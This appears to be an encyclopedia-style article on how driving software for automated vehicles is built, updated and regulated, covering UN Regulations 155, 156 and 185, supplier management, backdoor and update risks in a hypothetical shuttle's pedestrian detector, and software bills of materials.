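# Software update and supply-chain governance for AI-controlled vehicles

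## How driving software is built, changed and approved

Software update and supply-chain governance for automated vehicles means controlling what goes into a vehicle's driving software, who supplies it, and how it may change once the vehicle is on the road. It became a separate subject because vehicle regulation was designed for finished products. An authority examined a design, and the vehicles built to it changed little apart from wear and repairs. An automated vehicle keeps receiving new software for as long as it is in use, and some of what determines its behaviour is outside the vehicle.

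An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged. That task includes steering, accelerating, decelerating, lighting and signalling (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Lane-keeping assistance that a driver supervises is therefore not an ADS. Engineers design each ADS for an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it should work.

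### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical ADS as a chain of modules. A localisation layer compares sensor measurements with a stored map to locate the vehicle. Perception detects and classifies nearby objects, estimates their speed and marks the drivable area. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds.

Planning uses those forecasts, the vehicle's position and the map. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides it into three stages. Path planning finds a route from origin to destination, usually by written rules. Behaviour planning chooses what to do along the way, such as yielding or changing lane, often with probabilistic models because nobody can be sure what a cyclist will do next. Motion planning turns that choice into an exact path with speeds, and a control module converts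 the path into steering, braking and motor commands.

Engineers can debug and replace the modules of such a chain independently. However, *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) points out that errors accumulate from one module to the next. A team may also tune its perception module for a detection score that has little to do with good planning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this mismatch as the reason the field began to look for alternatives.

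*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines an end-to-end model as a single neural network that maps sensor observations to actions or to a planned path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* uses the term more loosely, for any learned system whose parts engineers train together around the final driving behaviour, even if those parts remain recognisable.

The large developers have moved towards end-to-end architectures. Tesla scrapped its old code in favour of one, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the robotaxi company Waymo is much closer to Tesla's approach than its reputation suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A second, a vision-language model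 trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. Waymo trains these parts together, but the model also produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts so that a separate layer on the vehicle can check each proposed path. That layer tests the path against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

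The choice of design affects how changes can be governed. In a chain of modules, a manufacturer can at least begin by testing a new pedestrian detector on its own. An end-to-end model may have no separate detector, in which case improving its recognition of pedestrians means retraining a network that also decides when to brake.

### Who makes what, and an invented shuttle

Few companies make a whole ADS. NVIDIA, the chip designer, sells vehicle makers a processor, an operating system, libraries that run neural networks, and driving software, for anything from assisted cars to driverless shuttles. Customers can take some or all of these. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment* (2026) describes another division of labour. Motional is responsible for perception, prediction and planning. The vehicle is a Hyundai IONIQ 5, and external assistance platforms support it.

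An invented vehicle will make the rules easier to follow. A manufacturer builds a small driverless shuttle that carries passengers between a railway station and a hospital. It writes the planning and control software itself. Three other parties are responsible for things the shuttle cannot drive without:

- A supplier provides the pedestrian detector, a trained neural network. The supplier keeps the training data and retrains the network when it sees fit.
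- The maintainers of an open-source project publish the inference library, the software that runs the trained detector on the shuttle's processor. They release new versions on their own schedule and have no contract with the manufacturer.
- A service company operates the remote route service, which sends the shuttle its route and its stopping points from a server. In effect it does part of the path planning from outside the vehicle.

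The shuttle follows the older, modular pattern. Waymo once had separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, but now calls that arrangement "modular spaghetti" and has consolidated it into fewer, larger models. A smaller manufacturer that buys its detector has less freedom to consolidate. Responsibility is easier to trace in a modular system because each part has an owner.

### What sets the vehicle's behaviour

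Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training. Together with the network's structure, they determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The shuttle's weights stay fixed between updates. According to a UN working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that catalogues vehicle regulations, regulated safety systems are not trained incrementally in the field, and retraining produces a new version that the manufacturer must validate again and release as a controlled update. The weights on the vehicle may differ from the ones the developers trained first. Waymo's largest models are too big to run on a car, so it trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their performance and installs those.

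The ordinary code around the network has parameters too. Suppose the shuttle brakes for a pedestrian when the detector's confidence exceeds 0.5, and an engineer raises the threshold to 0.6. The shuttle will no longer brake when the confidence is between 0.5 and 0.6, even though the network's weights haven't changed. *UN Regulation No. 156* includes "a change of the configuration parameters" in its definition of a software update.

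Waymo treats its maps as "another input", comparable to a sensor, and updates them continuously. The maps help in poor visibility and on complicated roads, so an error in them can do harm. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert from the International Telecommunication Union warned at a 2023 meeting of the UN working party on automated vehicles that map updates could negatively affect automated driving.

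Text is a newer influence on how vehicles drive. A driving model with a language component accepts instructions in words, whereas *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* says that purely visual models cannot be directed by explicit commands. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows that the company's driving model takes text prompts as input along with camera, lidar and radar data. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is physically clear, Waymo's vision-language model can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. If a developer rewords the standing instructions of such a model, the car may drive differently even though the model's weights are unchanged.

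The inference library and the processor carry out the network's arithmetic, and their effect on its output is easier to overlook. Different libraries and processors round numbers differently and add them in a different order, which can change the result. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) reports tests of one image-recognition network on an embedded NVIDIA computer. The network classified 76.6% of images correctly under TensorRT, NVIDIA's own inference library, and 72.0% under ONNX Runtime and JAX, which are open source. Each image took about 125 times as long under ONNX Runtime as under TensorRT. The ONNX Runtime figure was 285.5 milliseconds, in which time a shuttle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 2.4 metres.

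*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) examined individual decisions instead of average accuracy. None of the 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic changed any decisions. With TensorRT's default settings, which allow a shortened number format, 9 of 7,854 image decisions changed for one network. Converting to 8-bit numbers, which engineers do to make a network smaller and faster, produced larger differences. This conversion needs a small sample of inputs to set its scales, and two conversions made by the same recipe from different samples of 256 inputs disagreed on 3.44% of images for one network and 4.16% for another.

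The settings of a conversion probably matter more than the choice of library, because a gap of 4.6 points is hard to reconcile with the clean 32-bit results unless the libraries in the other experiment ran at different precision. The models tested were general image classifiers, not pedestrian detectors, so the percentages will not apply to the shuttle. The same mechanism will still affect the shuttle's detector, because it goes through the same kind of conversion.

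The last category is off-board inputs, which are data or instructions from outside the vehicle that affect its driving, such as maps, server settings or remote advice. The shuttle's route service is one example. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* gives the scope of the AI safety standard for road vehicles, which includes interactions with AI elements that are not part of the vehicle but can affect its safety.

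### Type approval and self-certification

Governments admit vehicles to the market in two main ways. Under type approval, an authority approves a vehicle design before sale, and the approval covers every vehicle built to that design. Under self-certification, the US system, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the standards, and the regulator afterwards tests vehicles on the market, investigates defects and presses for recalls.

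UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers cyber security, shows how type approval works. The vehicle manufacturer applies with a description of the vehicle type and supporting documents. The approval authority, the government body that grants type approval, often relies on a technical service, an organisation it appoints to examine documents and carry out tests. The authority or the technical service checks the manufacturer's paperwork and tests a sample of the security measures on a real vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rated high. If the authority is satisfied, it grants approval and has 14 days to upload it to a database that other countries' authorities can consult. Each vehicle of the type then carries a mark with an "E" and the number of the approving country.

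*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, states that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155. The manufacturer must show that it manages the risks its suppliers bring. The shuttle's manufacturer is therefore the only applicant, and it must answer for risks from the detector supplier, the library's maintainers and the route company.

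The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan use type approval and apply UN regulations under a 1958 agreement, whose parties recognise one another's approvals. The EU also has its own regulation for automated driving systems, published on EUR-Lex. It covers fully automated vehicles that carry passengers within a predefined area or on a predefined route with fixed start and end points, a description that fits the shuttle. China also approves models before sale, but against its own mandatory national standards. The United States and Canada rely on self-certification. Australia belongs to the 1958 agreement but issues no type approvals, as its representative noted in a session reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

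For countries outside the 1958 agreement, the UN has a 1998 agreement that produces Global Technical Regulations. These set common technical requirements without a system of approvals, and they do not bind manufacturers directly. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, explains that each party is expected to start its own national process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give its reasons in writing if it concludes that it cannot.

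### The UN rules and their dates

Four UN texts matter most here.

Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to have a cyber security management system (CSMS), meaning audited processes for finding and treating cyber risks, and to protect each vehicle type accordingly.

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates, including wireless (over-the-air) updates. It requires manufacturers to have a software update management system (SUMS), a set of audited processes for controlling updates. It also introduced the RXSWIN, an identifier for the software relevant to a vehicle's approval under a particular UN regulation, where X is the regulation's number. For example, the identifier for steering software is R79SWIN because Regulation 79 covers steering.

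Regulation 185 governs the safety of the ADS itself. Its central document is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Global Technical Regulation 26 covers the same ground as Regulation 185 for the parties to the 1998 agreement.

None of the four depends on a list of the software's components. Such a list, called a software bill of materials (SBOM), is machine-readable and records each component and its version. The shuttle's inference library would be one line in it.

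Certificates for both management systems last at most three years. When a CSMS certificate expires, Regulation 155 treats the expiry as a modification of the vehicle approvals that depend on the certificate, and the authority may withdraw them. Under Regulation 156, however, existing vehicle approvals remain valid after the SUMS certificate expires.

The main dates are these:

- June 2020: the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopts Regulations 155 and 156, as Zastrow (2021) records.
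- 22 January 2021: both enter into force. The date appears in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) and, for its companion, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*.
- July 2022: the EU begins to require Regulation 155 for new vehicle types, and in July 2024 for existing ones.
- 24 June 2026: the World Forum adopts Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, and amends about ninety older regulations so that they still make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.
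- 30 July 2026: China publishes its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had predicted that it would take effect in roughly a month. Until the regulation takes effect, the shuttle's manufacturer can obtain UN approvals for its cyber security and its update process, but not approval under Regulation 185 for how the shuttle drives.

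## Managing suppliers under the cybersecurity rules

Regulation 155 binds only the vehicle manufacturer, so the shuttle's manufacturer must get information, and sometimes repairs, from companies that the approval authority has no direct power over.

### What the manufacturer must show

Some supplier duties concern the manufacturer's processes, and others concern a particular vehicle type. For the processes, paragraph 7.2.2.5 of UNECE's official text requires the manufacturer to demonstrate how its CSMS will manage dependencies on "contracted suppliers, service providers" and its own sub-organisations. These dependencies can arise in any CSMS task: identifying and treating risks, testing, keeping the risk assessment current, watching for attacks and supplying data for their analysis. The approval authority checks this before it issues the certificate, which lasts up to three years. It may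 check again at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements.

For each vehicle type, paragraph 7.3.2 requires the manufacturer to identify and manage "supplier-related risks". Paragraph 7.3.3 adds an exhaustive risk assessment covering the vehicle's individual elements, their interactions and any external systems. Under paragraph 5.1.1(a), the authority or its technical service then checks that the manufacturer has taken the measures needed to "collect and verify" the required information through the supply chain. A manufacturer that only files its supplier's assurances has collected information without verifying it. The authority makes this check on documents, and tests a real vehicle to check the security measures. If the manufacturer doesn't provide enough information to assess the vehicle, paragraph 5.1.4 obliges the authority to refuse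 approval.

The detector company is clearly a contracted supplier, and the route company is a service provider. The maintainers of the inference library are neither, so paragraph 7.2.2.5 barely applies to them. The vehicle's risk assessment should still cover the library, because paragraph 7.3.3 applies to the vehicle's elements regardless of where they come from.

Annex 5 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, along with mitigations. These six bear on the shuttle's suppliers:

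| Threat in Annex 5 | Mitigation in Annex 5 | Example from the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 27.1: hardware or software engineered to enable an attack, or unable to stop one as designed | Cybersecurity best practices in development | Someone trains the detector to ignore people who wear a certain pattern |
| 12.3: manipulation of software before an update process that is itself intact | Secure update procedures | An intruder swaps the weights on the supplier's server before delivery |
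| 12.4: compromise of the software provider's cryptographic keys | Security controls for storing keys | A thief signs a false detector as genuine |
| 28.1: software bugs | Best practices and adequate security testing | A memory error in the inference library lets an attacker run code |
| 11.4: malicious messages of a kind that a supplier normally sends | The vehicle verifies the authenticity and integrity of messages | A forged message switches the detector into a test mode |
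| 2.1: an attack that stops a back-end server | Security controls, and recovery measures for critical servers | The route service goes offline with passengers on board |

The mitigation for threat 12.3 offers limited protection. A digital signature proves who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. If an intruder changes the weights before the supplier signs them, the signature will still be valid and the update will proceed normally. The annex also doesn't name corrupted training data as a threat, although paragraph 7.3.3 requires the manufacturer to consider "any other relevant risk".

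### How the duties reach the supplier

A supplier cannot obtain this approval because authorities grant it for vehicle types, not for parts. Suppliers cannot apply for the CSMS certificate either. The regulation defines a vehicle type partly by the essential features of its electronic architecture and external interfaces. There is also a technical reason to approve vehicles rather than parts, since the harm a compromised part can do depends on the system around it. A corrupted pedestrian detector would spoil some statistics in a camera that counts shoppers, but in the shuttle it could keep the vehicle from braking.

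The industry accepted the principle early. In April 2018 the trade associations for vehicle makers (OICA) and suppliers (CLEPA) proposed that the manufacturer should demonstrate "processes in place with his suppliers to ensure cybersecurity" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Cybersecurity*, 2018).

In practice, those processes result in a contract between the manufacturer and the supplier. The Vehicle Certification Agency says that manufacturers should pass security requirements on to any supplier that could introduce a risk to a vehicle type. It advises suppliers to consult each manufacturer they supply, because the requirements may differ. A company that sells the same detector to five manufacturers may therefore have to meet five different sets of terms.

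Italy's approval authority published its audit criteria in July 2022 and based them on UNECE's interpretation document, the agreed guidance on applying the regulation. A manufacturer fails the supplier requirement if its relevant contracts contain no cybersecurity requirements. To pass, it should understand its supply chain in depth, including subcontractors, and have documented how responsibility is divided. It should also have considered that well-resourced attackers might subvert a supplier. Its efforts should be proportionate to the risk from the part or service.

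The same guidance acknowledges that legally binding requirements are difficult to pass on beyond Tier 2 suppliers. A Tier 1 supplier sells to the vehicle manufacturer, and a Tier 2 supplier sells to Tier 1. The manufacturer can bind Tier 1 by contract and require it to bind Tier 2. Suppose the detector company (Tier 1) hires a firm (Tier 2) to label its training images, and the firm hires freelancers (Tier 3), who decide which shapes count as pedestrians. The manufacturer should know that the freelancers exist, but it will struggle to bind them.

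ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, gives manufacturers a method for managing suppliers. Regulation 155 doesn't make the standard compulsory, but authorities accept it as a basis for evidence. Clause 7 of the standard covers work that a customer and a supplier share. Before choosing a supplier, the customer evaluates whether the candidate can do the cybersecurity work during and after development. The candidate can offer a record of its capability, such as summaries of earlier assessments or evidence of how it handles incidents.

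The two companies then draw up a cybersecurity interface agreement. It names a contact on each side, assigns each activity to one of them, lists the information they will share, and sets milestones and a date or condition for the end of cybersecurity support. If a vulnerability later needs action, the companies must agree on what to do and who is responsible for each step. The agreement is useful mainly because it exposes tasks that each side had assumed the other would do. A likely example is monitoring research on new attacks that make pedestrian detectors give wrong results.

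### The shuttle's detector, from risk assessment to fix

The manufacturer begins with the risk assessment. The UN guidance suggests that elements contributing to vehicle safety may be critical, and the detector surely is, because there's no driver to brake if it misses someone. The manufacturer's engineers identify how an attacker could reach it: through the training data, the supplier's servers, the signing keys, the delivery of the weights, or the images from the shuttle's cameras. For each route, they estimate how much harm an attack could do and how difficult it would be. They use the results to decide what to ask of the supplier and what to build into the shuttle, such as a signature check before the processor loads new weights.

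The contract turns the requests into obligations. Regulation 155 prescribes no wording, but sensible terms for the detector would require the supplier to:

- report a vulnerability or an intrusion within a fixed time, say three days, including one at a subcontractor
- record the data, code and settings behind each version, and show the records to an auditor
- impose equivalent terms on the firm that labels its images
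- deliver a fix within a period that depends on severity
- support the detector until the last shuttle retires, or hand over what another company would need to take over.

The supplier then sends evidence, which may include test reports and a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, or TISAX, the motor industry's scheme for sharing security assessments. The UN guidance accepts both certificates as possible evidence. They are good evidence that the supplier protects its servers, but not that the detector resists a deceptive pattern on a coat, so the manufacturer has to test that itself. Under the Italian criteria, a manufacturer fails on testing if it accepts vendors' claims without checking them.

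The manufacturer can inspect the supplier under their contract, and the approval authority audits the manufacturer. In Italy a team of two or three people spends at most five days on site examining the whole CSMS, which leaves limited time for any one supplier. The team scores each of 14 requirements 2, 1 or 0. An average of at least 1.7 is a pass, and an average between 1.4 and 1.7 leads to corrective action and another audit, but any zero is a fail. Mediocre supplier management can therefore pass if everything else is good. If the shuttle's manufacturer scored 2 on everything except suppliers, it would pass with a 1 for suppliers, averaging 1.93, but fail with a 0, even though its average would still be 1.86. Italian auditors return at least once a year while the certificate lasts.

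Italy set these thresholds itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026), China's expert told the UN working party in May 2022 that the lack of pass/fail criteria in Regulation 155 made it hard to base a national standard on it. Authorities must share their methods with one another through the database that also holds the approvals. The regulation does not require them to publish their audit findings, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well suppliers comply. Auditors will also face stricter rules under an amendment that the World Forum considered in March 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2025), it requires technical services that audit management systems to meet ISO/IEC 17021, the standard for bodies that certify such systems.

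Suppose that eight months after the shuttle enters service, a researcher shows the supplier that a printed pattern can hide a pedestrian from the detector. The supplier notifies the manufacturer two days later, as the contract requires. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to mitigate such vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe", without giving a number of days. Under the UN guidance, the manufacturer should set its own deadlines by severity and be able to justify them. Retraining might take weeks, so the manufacturer needs a quicker interim measure, such as lowering the shuttle's speed, relying more on other sensors or withdrawing the vehicles. It must also report the results of its monitoring to the authority at least once a year.

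The fix is a retrained detector. The manufacturer tests whether the pattern still works and whether retraining made the detector worse at anything else. Under paragraph 8.1, it must notify the authority of any modification that affects the type's technical performance on cybersecurity or the documents required for approval. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or order further assessment. The manufacturer uses its SUMS to assess whether the update also affects the shuttle's other approvals.

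### When the supplier refuses or closes down

Suppliers have commercial reasons to withhold training data and source code, which are expensive to produce and could be used by a competitor. Paragraph 3.2.2 of Regulation 155 makes some allowance for this. The manufacturer or its suppliers must provide "sufficient information" for the authority's checks even where it is proprietary, and the authority must keep it confidential. A supplier can thus show its records to the authority without showing them to its customer. That may satisfy the authority, but it does not help the manufacturer meet its own duty to verify.

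If the supplier withholds the training data, the manufacturer loses its best chance of finding a backdoor, a hidden response that someone has trained into the network. A detector with a backdoor may recognise pedestrians well until one of them wears the trigger, such as a yellow square on a sleeve. The manufacturer can test millions of ordinary images without finding it. With the data, an analyst could at least search for images with yellow squares and suspicious labels, though the search may fail because the data set may be enormous and the trigger subtle.

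The effect of withholding source code depends on which code is missing. Without the code that runs alongside the detector, the manufacturer can't inspect that code for bugs or repair it. If the training code is missing, the manufacturer can still run and test the network, but it can't reproduce the supplier's results or retrain the network in the same way. Regulation 155 doesn't entitle a manufacturer to either kind of code. It can negotiate access, arrange an inspection by an independent laboratory, add a second detection method that doesn't depend on the supplier, or buy elsewhere.

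A supplier's closure is worse, because the manufacturer's duties continue. The CSMS must cover the post-production phase, which the regulation defines as lasting until no vehicle of the type is still in operation. The manufacturer must also keep the material it opened for inspection available for at least ten years after production of the type ends. If some of that material is stored only on the supplier's servers, the manufacturer will struggle to meet this requirement once they are switched off.

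The shuttles would go on running, since each one carries its own copy of the weights, but nobody would be left to retrain the detector when the next vulnerability is found. Under the UN guidance, a CSMS may plan for the end of support, including by disconnecting functions that aren't mandatory. A driverless shuttle can't operate without pedestrian detection, so disconnecting the detector would mean retiring the shuttle. The usual precaution is escrow, in which a third party holds the supplier's code, weights and data and releases them to the manufacturer if the supplier fails. If only the neural network's weights were deposited, the manufacturer could adjust the network with its own images, but it would not know what the original data contained or be able to rebuild the detector from scratch.

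### A detector that simply gets worse

Some supplier problems are not security problems. Suppose the supplier retrains the detector on more night-time images, and it becomes better at night but misses more people in wheelchairs by day. This matters a great deal because the shuttle serves a hospital, but it is doubtful whether Regulation 155 covers it, since nobody has attacked the system.

UNECE's text defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". It doesn't define a cyber threat, but it defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, organisation or individual. Careless retraining fits that definition well enough. Annex 5 also covers some accidents, including the loss of cloud data, mistakes by administrators and worn-out IT components. A manufacturer could make a respectable argument from these passages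 that the wheelchair problem falls under its CSMS.

The stronger argument is that an accidental loss of accuracy probably falls outside Regulation 155 unless it also helps an attacker, for example by making a detector easier to fool with a printed pattern. The regulation defines risk as the potential that a threat will "exploit vulnerabilities of a vehicle", and a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit. A detector that overlooks wheelchairs harms people without anyone exploiting it. The accidents in Annex 5 all concern the loss, leak or corruption of data, not a part that performs its task badly. The annex mentions software bugs only as a possible basis for vulnerabilities that somebody could exploit.

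If the loss of accuracy is outside the regulation, paragraph 8.1 probably doesn't require the manufacturer to notify the authority of the new version, and a supplier that keeps to the cybersecurity agreement has done nothing wrong by delivering it. The manufacturer should therefore add separate accuracy terms to the contract, with minimum detection rates for each group of pedestrians, a ban on unannounced retraining and a right to reject a version. Once in force, Regulation 185 will address the safety of the driving system directly.

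### Proposals to amend Regulation 155

The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted several changes to Regulation 155 and its guidance at its session of 14 to 18 September 2026. The World Forum is due to consider them in March 2027. Other proposals remain with an informal working group on cyber security and software updates. GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026) summarises the group's September minutes.

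Component approval would change the supplier's position most. Under a British concept, a manufacturer of electronic sub-assemblies could obtain approval for them under Regulation 155, and would have its own CSMS, risk assessment and reporting duties. Installing the part in an already approved vehicle would require a further approval. According to a June 2026 paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), the risk assessment must leave no gaps between the vehicle, the component and the installation. Manufacturers would find that difficult alone, so they would need contracts for sharing vulnerability information and a clear division of responsibilities. For components that send data to the vehicle or control it, the paper calls for component approval and a joint risk analysis.

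The version before the group in September is narrower, covering only components that draw power from the vehicle or read data through already approved interfaces, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155*. The shuttle's detector would not qualify because it sends people's locations to the planning software. One idea from the discussions would help when suppliers close. According to answers to members' questions in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155*, a component maker must tell the vehicle manufacturer when it will stop supporting a component. The group has yet to discuss what should follow from that, and it plans to submit a working document in January 2027.

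The proposal on scope is related to the one on multi-stage vehicles, which one company builds and another transforms, as when a converter turns a van into an ambulance. Strictly applied, Regulation 155 could require a new cybersecurity assessment for fitting a refrigerator. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* describes the scope proposal as tabled in May, which would exempt equipment of negligible cyber risk that uses an approved interface, and ordinary unmodified equipment that connects only for power. The accompanying guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), would require new approval for a transformed vehicle unless the manufacturer gives clear evidence that the original approval remains valid. The working party adopted texts on both subjects in September. Under the guidance as proposed, a converter would have a fair chance of avoiding a new approval if it added a powered ramp to the shuttle,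 but not if it added a second route service.

The United Kingdom has also proposed rules on remote operation. In April 2026, it argued that Regulation 155 covers risks from suppliers but doesn't specify how manufacturers should manage risks from organisations downstream, such as a customer that operates an automated fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2026). Attackers who break into the operator's systems could send unauthorised requests to the vehicles. The UK wants manufacturers to identify these risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need.

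The UK's point applies to the route service. If the shuttle's manufacturer hires the route company, the company is a service provider under paragraph 7.2.2.5. If the transport operator hires it, the manufacturer has no contract with the company, even though the same server sends the shuttle the same instructions. Paragraph 7.3.3 still requires the manufacturer to assess external systems, so the UK's case is weaker on identifying the risk than on controlling it. The working group decided in its summer session that the proposal needed more work. It did not discuss the proposal in September, though it invited members to consider a general revision of Annex 5.

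The sharpest dispute is over whether one authority should issue both the CSMS certificate and the type approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records a change to the guidance, which since 2023 has explained that an authority may recognise a certificate from another country's authority. Germany then reported a case in which the certificate and the approval came from different authorities, which had made assessment and enforcement difficult. With France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK, it proposed in May 2026 that authorities should refuse approval when a different authority issued the certificate. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) gives two reasons for the proposal: a single authority can assess the whole of a manufacturer's cybersecurity, and manufacturers will know which authority they must report to.

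OICA, CLEPA and CLCCR, which represents makers of trailers and vehicle bodies, object that many manufacturers use several approval authorities, each of which would have to certify the same company-wide CSMS. They also argue, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026), that the legal consequences of a challenge to one certificate would be unclear, and they asked that authorities be free to agree to accept one another's certificates. For supplier oversight, Germany and its allies have the better argument, because an authority that has audited how the shuttle's manufacturer selects and monitors suppliers will be better placed to notice if the file on the detector doesn't match. Repeated audits do add costs, but mainly for large manufacturers that choose to use several authorities. The working party adopted an amended version of the proposal in September, and it now awaits the vote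 in March.

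## Tracking third-party libraries and AI components

The shuttle's inference library is maintained by volunteers who don't know that the shuttle uses it. If they find a security flaw, they will publish it with a corrected version, but they won't know to alert the manufacturer, so the manufacturer has to watch for such notices itself. To recognize which ones apply, it needs to know which version of the library each shuttle runs and what other software the library depends on. A software bill of materials (SBOM) records these components and their versions.

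### Building the list

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) is the nearest thing to a common standard. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with 17 partner agencies, most of them outside the United States. The document lists 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including who generated it, when and with what tool. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes.

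The inference library is a direct dependency because the manufacturer chose it. The components that the library needs are indirect dependencies, and they may need others. CISA's partners now expect an SBOM to include every component at every level, whereas the 2021 edition covered only the top level. If a vulnerable component isn't on a complete list, the manufacturer can conclude that the shuttle isn't affected.

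Part of the SBOM for the shuttle's library might look like this (all the entries are invented):

| Component | Version | Producer | Needed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference library | 4.2.1 | Open-source project | Shuttle's perception software |
| Model-file reader | 3.1.0 | University laboratory | Inference library |
| Matrix library | 2.8.3 | Processor maker | Inference library |
| Compression library | 1.0.6 | Unknown | Model-file reader |

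The manufacturer chose only the first of these components. The last has no identifiable producer, and CISA asks the SBOM's author to say so rather than leave the field blank. The author should also distinguish information that nobody has from information that someone is withholding.

The contents of the component list depend on when the manufacturer generates it. A scan of the source code may include test tools that never reach the vehicle and miss libraries that the build process adds. A scan of the finished program leaves out the test tools, but it may miss a library whose code the developers copied and edited. CISA advises listing borrowed code as a separate version of the original project, so that anyone who learns of a flaw in the original can trace it to the copy.

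Each new build needs a new SBOM, even if the only change is an updated dependency. Since an SBOM describes a software version and not a vehicle, the manufacturer must also record which shuttles run which version.

### From a published flaw to a decision

Public databases list known vulnerabilities and the versions they affect. A scanner compares these entries with the components in the SBOM. It preferably matches them by a standard identifier, because one library may go by several names.

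A software bill of materials (SBOM) must record the exact version of each installed component. Haque, Erfan and colleagues (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles*, scanned Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They flagged several packages, including tar-fs, which unpacks archives and has a flaw that lets a malicious archive overwrite files outside the intended folder. Versions 1.16.4, 2.1.2 and 3.0.7 contain the fix. One entry in Apollo's files requests any version 2 release from 2.0.0 onwards, which allows releases with or without the fix. An SBOM that recorded only this range would not show whether the installed release has the flaw.

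Matching a component to a known vulnerability shows that the vulnerable component is present, but not that an attacker could exploit it in this particular product. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document covers exploitability by giving each vulnerability one of four statuses for that product: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" status should come with a reason, for example that the vulnerable code never runs.

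Suppose researchers publish a flaw in how the shuttle's compression library creates archives, but the shuttle only opens them. The engineers can fairly report the shuttle as "not affected" if they have confirmed that nothing calls the faulty function.

The flaw in the model-file reader lets a malformed file run an attacker's code. "Affected" is a safer answer than "not affected", even though the shuttle accepts only signed model files, because someone could steal the signing key or alter a file before it is signed. Annex 5 of Regulation 155 lists both threats. The answer should list the signature check as a temporary defence and give a date for the repair. The manufacturer must test the repaired library with the detector, because a new version can change the detector's output.

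### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 and its American and Chinese counterparts don't require an SBOM by name, but all three contain provisions that are hard to meet without one.

UNECE Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor vulnerabilities continually, including in vehicles already on the road. Annex 5 identifies software that nobody has tested for "known bad code" as a risk, and a manufacturer can hardly run that test without knowing what code it has. The regulation comes closest to requiring a list in its application form, which covers the components relevant to cyber security but not their versions or dependencies. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to identify the software versions in approved systems, but this does not amount to an inventory of libraries.

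The US regulator, NHTSA, gives more specific guidance in its 2022 cybersecurity best practices. It recommends that manufacturers and suppliers keep a database of the hardware and software components in each control unit and each assembled vehicle, with a log of version updates over the vehicle's life. The records should be detailed enough that manufacturers can quickly identify which vehicles a new flaw in an open-source component affects. The shuttle's manufacturer needs records like these, but the guidance is voluntary.

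China's GB 44495, the mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system that covers suppliers, but it adds a deadline for dealing with known vulnerabilities. Externally connected systems, such as those for remote control, must not contain any unaddressed high-severity vulnerability that a recognised automotive vulnerability platform published more than six months earlier. A manufacturer needs a component inventory to be confident that its systems comply. The deadline may not apply to a library in the shuttle's perception computer, which has no direct outside connection.

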